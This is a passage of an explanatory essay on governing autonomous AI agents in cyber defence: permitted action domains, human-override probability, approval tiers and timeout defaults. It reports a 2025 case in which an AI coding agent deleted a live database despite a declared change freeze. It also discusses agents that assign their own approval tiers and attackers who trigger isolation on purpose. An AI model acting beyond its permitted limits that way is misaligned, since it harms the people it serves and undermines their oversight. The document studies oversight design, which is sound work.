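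domain ⊆ A × T × D × P

A × T × D × P is the set of all combinations of one item from each dimension, and ⊆ means that the organisation permits only some of them. If a hospital permits software to isolate a laptop on an ordinary night, the software may not therefore isolate it during an upgrade, or isolate a server instead. Kang and colleagues give this example for a company:

| Dimension | Software may act alone | Outside the software's own authority |
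|---|---|---|
| Assets | Machines outside live production; accounts in a sandbox | Production access roles; services that customers use |
| Times | Supervised normal operation; approved quiet periods | Maintenance, migrations, deployments and change freezes |
| Data | Public, internal and low-sensitivity data | Sensitive personal data; trade secrets |
| Actions | Observe, alert, slow traffic, isolate one machine | Revoke credentials across the organisation; change policies that affect several customers |

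This company lets software isolate almost nothing that its customers would notice losing. An additional rule can relax the limits during a severe attack. If the software finds a strong sign of ransomware and the system has recently passed an integrity check, the company may temporarily let the software isolate a production system too.

The software works in one of four control states:

- s0, advisory: the software proposes an action and a person approves it.
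- s1, reversible automated: the software acts alone, and staff or software can undo the action within a set time.
- s2, high-impact automated: the software acts alone under prior authorisation, and people must review the action afterwards.
- s3, halt: the organisation suspends the software and leaves it only minimal authority.

The advisory state puts a human in the loop. The two automated states put a human on the loop only if somebody is awake and able to intervene, and Kang and colleagues propose measuring this:

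P = Pr[a qualified person can override the action within the time limit]

P in this formula is a probability, unrelated to the P for permitted actions. An organisation estimates it for each state and time from its on-call records, tests of the override channel, and logs of how fast staff acknowledge alerts. Suppose a hospital sets a limit of five minutes and runs 40 drills by day and 40 at night. If analysts override the software in time in 38 of the daytime drills and 28 of the night drills, P is 0.95 by day and 0.70 at night. The night shift misses six times as many overrides, though the hospital might describe both shifts as having a human on the loop. P also depends on the time limit. With a limit of one hour, it might be close to 1 on both shifts, but an hour without drug charts may be too long for the wards.

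After an incident, investigators combine three findings in an accountability formula:

L = α·1[action outside domain] + β(1 − P) + γ·1[safe-harbour condition broken]

Each expression 1[...] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 if false. The weights α, β and γ are policy choices. A higher L means that the organisation that deployed the software bears more responsibility. With invented weights of 5, 3 and 2, an action inside the domain with every condition met scores 0.15 by day and 0.9 at night. The same action at night scores 5.9 if it falls outside the domain, and 7.9 if the organisation has also broken a condition.

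Kang and colleagues intend L to organise an investigation, not to calculate damages. The formula omits the size of the harm, so wrongly isolating a printer could score as high as wrongly isolating the drug-chart server. It also omits harm caused by waiting, so a hospital could keep its score low by leaving the software in the advisory state while ransomware spreads.

The "safe harbour" in the formula consists of seven conditions, and an organisation qualifies only if it meets all of them:

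1. It has declared a permitted domain, with version numbers and a list of forbidden actions.
2. It has authorised high-impact actions in advance, and people can review them within the time limit.
3. It has evidence from independent evaluation, including simulated attacks and runs in "shadow mode", where the software records what it would have done without doing it.
4. It keeps logs that nobody can alter unnoticed, covering inputs, software versions, commands and overrides.
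5. It installs safety-critical updates by the vendor's deadline.
6. It has several ways to override the software, and rehearses overriding and undoing actions on a published schedule.
7. It reports incidents to the competent registry after 24 hours, 72 hours and 30 days.

This safe harbour is a way of collecting evidence of due care. In law, a safe harbour ordinarily protects anyone who meets its conditions from liability, but under this one a court could still find the organisation negligent.

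### A data migration mistaken for ransomware

Kang and colleagues test the framework on an agent that detects software renaming large numbers of files on a critical application server. The agent classifies this as ransomware, so it isolates the server, ends users' sessions and freezes the account under which the server's programs run. But the renaming was part of a bulk data migration that the organisation had approved, and the isolation interrupts a service that customers use.

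The investigators start with the control state, which is s1 (reversible automated) in the paper. They then find that the action was outside the permitted domain, because the domain contained no information about the migration. The other checks pass. At least 95% of the required evidence is available, staff could override the software within the time limit in at least 95% of cases, and the organisation has rehearsed undoing the isolation. L is therefore α + β(1 − P), with most of it coming from the first term.

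The investigators hold the deploying organisation responsible for failing to connect its calendar of planned changes to the agent. The supplier should have tested how the agent reacts when ordinary activity changes, and the infrastructure provider should have delivered logs good enough to serve as evidence. The organisation suspends safe-harbour status for the response procedure that failed. In future, the agent must drop to the advisory state when it has no information about planned changes, and must find two independent signs of ransomware before it contains anything. If it repeatedly raised false alarms on the same kind of critical system, it would lose the authority to act alone there.

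Two steps in this analysis are doubtful. If the organisation forgot to mention migrations, a literal reading puts the isolation inside the domain, because nothing excluded it. The finding makes sense only if the domain also includes a rule that missing information suspends the permission, as in the company example above. The control state looks wrong too. Kang and colleagues give freezing a program's account on a critical system as an example of a high-impact action, and the agent did that here. High-impact actions on accounts or customer services require approval from two people, so the agent should also have failed the check on human involvement.

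Kang and colleagues reasoned through two invented incidents and did not measure a working SOC, so the passes and failures follow from their assumptions. They say that real organisations would have to calibrate the weights and thresholds. The example still shows a practical weakness, because a hospital can give software an accurate list of its servers but forget to include the maintenance calendar.

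### What three other designs let software do alone

Three other papers from 2026 also sort actions into tiers. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem) covers software security in general. *An Organization-Scoped LLM Agent Runtime Architecture for Regulated Cybersecurity Operations* (Fatouros, Makridis and colleagues) is for financial firms. *SENTINEL-RL* (Vallabhaneni, Cagwin and Wild) describes a prototype that investigates suspicious logins.

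| Design | Runs alone | Needs an analyst's approval or countersignature | Needs approval from a named or more senior person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ghanem | Ranking alerts; blocking an address with automatic expiry; isolating a production machine if automatic restoration exists and staff have tested it | Isolating a production machine without tested restoration | Changing the software's permissions, retraining a model or disabling a control |
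| Fatouros and colleagues | Gathering information, triage and summaries | Reversible containment; drafting a notice to a regulator | Containment with side effects, or actions that affect customers or are hard to reverse, with a recorded justification |
| Vallabhaneni and colleagues | Read-only queries; reversible containment, such as quarantining an inbox, after a second program has checked the reasoning | No separate tier | Disconnecting a machine or shutting down a network segment, with the analyst's identity in the log |

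The designs differ on how much approval is needed to isolate a single machine. Ghanem would let software do it after restoration has been tested successfully, Fatouros and colleagues would require at least a countersignature, and Vallabhaneni and colleagues treat disconnection as irreversible and always require a person. SecODD gives isolation as its standard example of a reversible action. All the papers require less approval for reversible actions, so an organisation has to work out how long it can do without each of its machines before it can copy an approval tier from any of them.

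Ghanem gives the fullest reasons for his tiers. He asks how bad a mistake would be, how quickly staff can undo the action, whether a person has time to review it, whether something independent of the acting model can check it, and whether an attacker can influence the information behind it. If a competent person would not have enough time for the review, he does not consider approving the individual action an option. In his view, the organisation must then either authorise the action in advance or not automate it.

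Fatouros and colleagues' design is more cautious than its tiers suggest. In their example, an agent suspects that an email asking for a transfer of €184,000 impersonates a client. It proposes holding the payment and drafting a notice to the regulator. Both actions are reversible, yet both wait for an analyst. However, the agent itself assigns each action to a tier, based on the action's type, severity and reversibility and the agent's own confidence. The researchers have not yet tested this sorting, and their planned test allows some errors. A wrongly sorted action could run without the approval it needs.

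Vallabhaneni and colleagues contradict themselves about the middle tier. In one passage, reversible containment runs automatically after the second program's check, but in others a person must approve every change to the infrastructure. They also report that a full cycle, including human approval, takes a median of 6.3 seconds, but their timing stops when the recommendation reaches the analyst's screen, so the figure leaves out the analyst's decision. Their safeguards include evidence from two sources, a trial run of each action in a simulated copy of the network, and a script to reverse the action. Their published tests cover detection and speed, but not the trial runs or the scripts.

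### Recommendations for smart grids

Yazdinejad, Karimipour and Nathwani (2026), in *Governing Machine-speed Cyber Defence*, a Canadian policy paper in the Balsillie Papers series, propose advance approval for electricity grids. They describe a "governance latency gap", which arises when safe operation requires action faster than people can judge, authorise or account for it. Since nobody can approve the action at the time, they would hold people accountable for the system's design and limits instead. They recommend four principles:

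- bounded autonomy that rests on human judgement
- explicit thresholds at which a person must intervene
- records from which auditors can reconstruct what the system did
- coordination between countries whose networks the action could affect

Yazdinejad and colleagues describe a scenario in which an agent at a substation detects what look like malicious commands to the protective relays. The agent is allowed to respond within milliseconds by isolating parts of the network, rerouting control traffic, blocking outside addresses and setting up decoys. It needs human authorisation to change the relays' protection logic or operate physical switches. Yazdinejad and colleagues say this restriction is typical of current practice.

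The restriction protects the relays, but operators may still be unable to see or control the substation's equipment if the agent isolates or reroutes the wrong control traffic, as at the chemical works. A grid operator would have to add a rule against that, and the agent would still have to meet the conditions that engineers set for automatic protection in plants.

The need for a response within milliseconds is also less certain than the paper suggests. Relays have to clear a short circuit that quickly, but Yazdinejad and colleagues cite no network intrusion that defenders had to contain as fast. They acknowledge that the scenario is stylised and that fully independent agents remain largely conceptual.

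An agent that blocks or reroutes traffic may disturb a neighbouring grid before anyone there has heard of the attack. The G7, OECD and UN frameworks reviewed contain relevant values but no enforceable limits on automated defence. One proposal is for the G7 to set expectations, the OECD to develop tests, and the UN to extend its norms to private operators. Two neighbouring utilities could act sooner by agreeing which links either may cut without calling the other first.

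### Attackers who trigger isolation on purpose

In the other scenario in *SecODD*, an organisation's clocks no longer agree after maintenance, so the time-based codes that staff use to log in stop working. The software mistakes the burst of failed logins for an attack and revokes credentials across the organisation. The scenario involves no attacker, but an outsider could produce a similar burst by entering wrong codes on purpose, and might need to do little else to make the software cause an outage.

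Ghanem's criterion about attackers' influence covers this danger, but his rules leave it partly unresolved. Suppose unusual file activity could trigger the isolation of a server. The action is quick to undo and there is no time for review, so it qualifies for advance authorisation. But it is also hard to verify and open to manipulation, so under another of his rules the software should only give advice. Ghanem does not say which rule takes precedence, so a cautious hospital would follow the stricter one for important servers.

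The best reply to the objection is to choose triggers according to who can produce them. Anyone on the internet can cause failed logins, so the software should respond to them mildly. Kang and colleagues suggest limiting the rate of attempts or asking for further proof of identity, which keeps the accounts usable. An attacker normally has to be inside the network to rename thousands of files on a server, so isolation removes a real intruder's access, even if the intruder wanted the outage.

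Requiring two signs of an attack helps more against accidents, such as the migration, than against a deliberate trigger. An intruder who controls the server can produce both signs by renaming files and contacting a known malicious address. More evidence won't help in that case, because the alert is correct. The hospital has to limit what the software may isolate or have a standby ready.

A cap on the number of isolations limits the damage further but creates a new weakness. If the software may isolate five machines an hour, an attacker can use up that allowance on unimportant laptops before encrypting servers. The hospital can reduce this risk by having the software page a person when it reaches the cap and by leaving milder actions, such as blocking addresses, uncapped.

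### Permissions that go out of date

A list of permitted actions goes out of date as the organisation changes. A spare server that a hospital put on the list in March may hold the backup drug charts by September. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 machines and 2% of them change purpose each month. After a year without a review, about 215 machines will have changed purpose at least once. With a review every three months, no more than about 60 will have changed since the last review.

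Expiry dates on advance approvals force people to review them. In Fatouros and colleagues' design, every permission expires, and the software cannot act without a valid one. But each permission covers a single task, such as handling one alert, so a new one may simply repeat an old mistake in the policy. Kang and colleagues address the policy itself by requiring version numbers for the permitted domain and suspending the software's authority if staff fail a rehearsal of undoing its actions. Ghanem adds that updating a model can change which errors it shares with the tools that check it, so an organisation should measure these shared errors again after every update.

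A permission can also expire just before it is needed. If the hospital's permission runs out at midnight and the ransomware starts at 2:00, the software can only request approval. The hospital should therefore warn the permission's owner weeks before the expiry date. It could also let the software keep taking a few mild actions after the permission expires.

### Reversible actions that add up

Staff may be able to reverse any single isolation but not fifty of them in time. Suppose a hospital's only available technician needs six minutes to check and reconnect a nursing station, and the wards can manage without their stations for 30 minutes. The technician can restore five stations in that time. If the software isolates a sixth with the same command, the hospital can no longer restore them all within the limit.

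An organisation can set limits for each service as well as for each action. For example, the hospital could require the software to leave at least two of the three stations on every ward connected. Vallabhaneni and colleagues' simulated network could help find less obvious combinations, such as isolating the only remaining server that translates names into network addresses. The simulation would have to include the isolations already in force, and would be only as good as the hospital's map of which systems depend on which.

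Reconnecting a system also does not undo what happened while it was offline, such as a patient missing a dose. Kang and colleagues measure recovery time from the start of the rollback until the system is back in a safe state. A false isolation that lasts all night but takes two minutes to reverse would score well on that measure. The hospital therefore needs a second limit, on the total time a service may be unavailable.

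### Approval in name only

Approval given in advance can involve as little thought as approving a request in a hurry at night. A hospital board that approves "automated response to malicious activity" has not decided whether software may isolate the drug-chart server. Deciding in advance avoids the fatigue of answering forty requests an hour, but a careless approval then applies to every later alert.

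Ghanem proposes separating three jobs. An operator approves single actions, a supervisor watches the automated ones and can stop them, and an accountable owner sets the limits and answers for the result. The owner must not belong to the team that builds or runs the software. Every extension of the software's authority is recorded with the name of the person who allowed it, which makes it harder for that authority to grow unnoticed.

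Ghanem also predicts that, when there are many actions, people will catch more errors by checking a sample of automated ones than by approving each one. Nobody has tested this directly. He says the prediction would be refuted if evidence showed that approvers keep catching the same share of errors as the number of actions rises.

Shadow mode, in which the software records what it would have isolated but takes no action, is a practical way to show a system's owner what she would be approving. Suppose the hospital runs its software this way for three months, and the drug-chart server appears on the list four times, three of them during backups. The owner might refuse approval, or she might approve isolation only outside the backup window.

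A signed permission also needs a technical barrier to enforce its limits. Ghanem recounts a public trial in 2025 in which an AI coding agent deleted a live database even though its user had declared a freeze on changes. The user recovered the data from a snapshot, and the vendor then made the separation of test and live data automatic. If a hospital forbids its software to isolate a server, it should also remove the access the software would need to do so. Even with good advance approval, Article 14 of the AI Act would require high-risk systems to have people who can monitor and stop them.

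### Temporary isolation and what happens when nobody answers

An organisation can also let the software isolate a machine at once and have a person confirm or lift the isolation afterwards. If nobody answers before a deadline, the isolation either lapses, which reconnects the machine, or stays in place while the software calls more people.

A related method gives people a short time to object before the software acts. *Self-Healing by design* (Finner, Kumarswamy-Das and Gijsen, 2026) describes a demonstration program that uses this method, from the Dutch research organisation TNO and modelled on naval radar and air traffic control. The program regularly restarts its parts from clean copies to remove any malware. Before it restarts the main display, it shows a countdown with buttons to restart now or postpone, though not indefinitely, and the operator switches to a simpler backup display.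 Finner and colleagues used the program to illustrate design principles and report no measurements of how operators reacted.

A countdown of length c limits the approval delay. If the alert comes at time D and a person would take A to answer, the software acts at D + A or D + c, whichever is earlier, unless the person postpones it. In the earlier hospital example, the alert came after 10 minutes and the answer after another 45. A five-minute countdown would move containment from minute 55 to minute 15, before the average breakout at minute 29.

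Temporary isolation acts even sooner, at minute 10. If it lapses after 30 minutes, the server reconnects at minute 40, 15 minutes before the person would have answered, and an attacker still on the server can carry on. A time limit therefore makes sense only if it is longer than people usually take to answer. The software should also check for signs of the attack before it reconnects the server, although a patient attacker can stay quiet until the time limit expires.

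The choice between the two defaults depends on what would happen after the deadline. Let q be the chance that the alert is true, h the harm from reconnecting a machine that is under attack, f the hourly cost of a false isolation, and w the number of hours until somebody arrives. Keeping the machine isolated is better when

qh > (1 − q)fw

Suppose q is 0.5, h is £400,000 and staff arrive in eight hours. If isolating a laptop costs £30 an hour in lost work, the left side is £200,000 and the right side is £120, so the laptop should stay isolated. M&S lost about £60,000 an hour without online sales. At that rate, the right side is about £240,000, so the web shop should reconnect. But the margin is small, and if the attacker could also steal customers' data from the shop, h would be much higher and the shop should stay offline.

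The next table suggests defaults for several systems. The choices are illustrative and assume that the organisation has tested them.

| System | What the software does at once | If nobody answers | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office laptop | Isolates it | It stays isolated until staff arrive | One person loses some work |
| Ordinary user's account | Locks it for 30 minutes | The lock lapses, and the next login needs further proof of identity | A long lock can seriously affect the person |
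| Administrator's account | Locks it | It stays locked, and staff use an emergency account | An attacker could use it to reach everything |
| Payment server with a standby | Isolates it and switches to the standby | It stays isolated, and the software calls the next manager | Payments continue |
| Infusion-pump gateway | Freezes drug libraries and blocks unneeded connections | These limits stay, and the gateway remains online | Nurses still receive alarms |
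| Link between a plant and its office network | Cuts it | It stays cut for as long as the plant can safely run alone, and calls continue | Operators keep control of the process |
| Controller inside the plant | Alerts the operator | It stays connected | Isolation could cause an accident |

The systems that stay isolated are out of service until somebody answers, so the software has to keep calling. The hospital also has to know who can reconnect a machine, since a deputy who can confirm an isolation may not have the access to end it.

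A default may also have to change during an incident. In TNO's program, if an operator has switched to the backup display, the main one probably has a problem, so the software postpones restarting the backup. The bank's arrangement described earlier works the same way, since software can isolate one payment server but not both. Finner and colleagues also describe keeping an important radar running even though an attacker has probably compromised it, because losing the radar then would be worse. They would leave such exceptions to carefully tested rules or to a person who can override the software.
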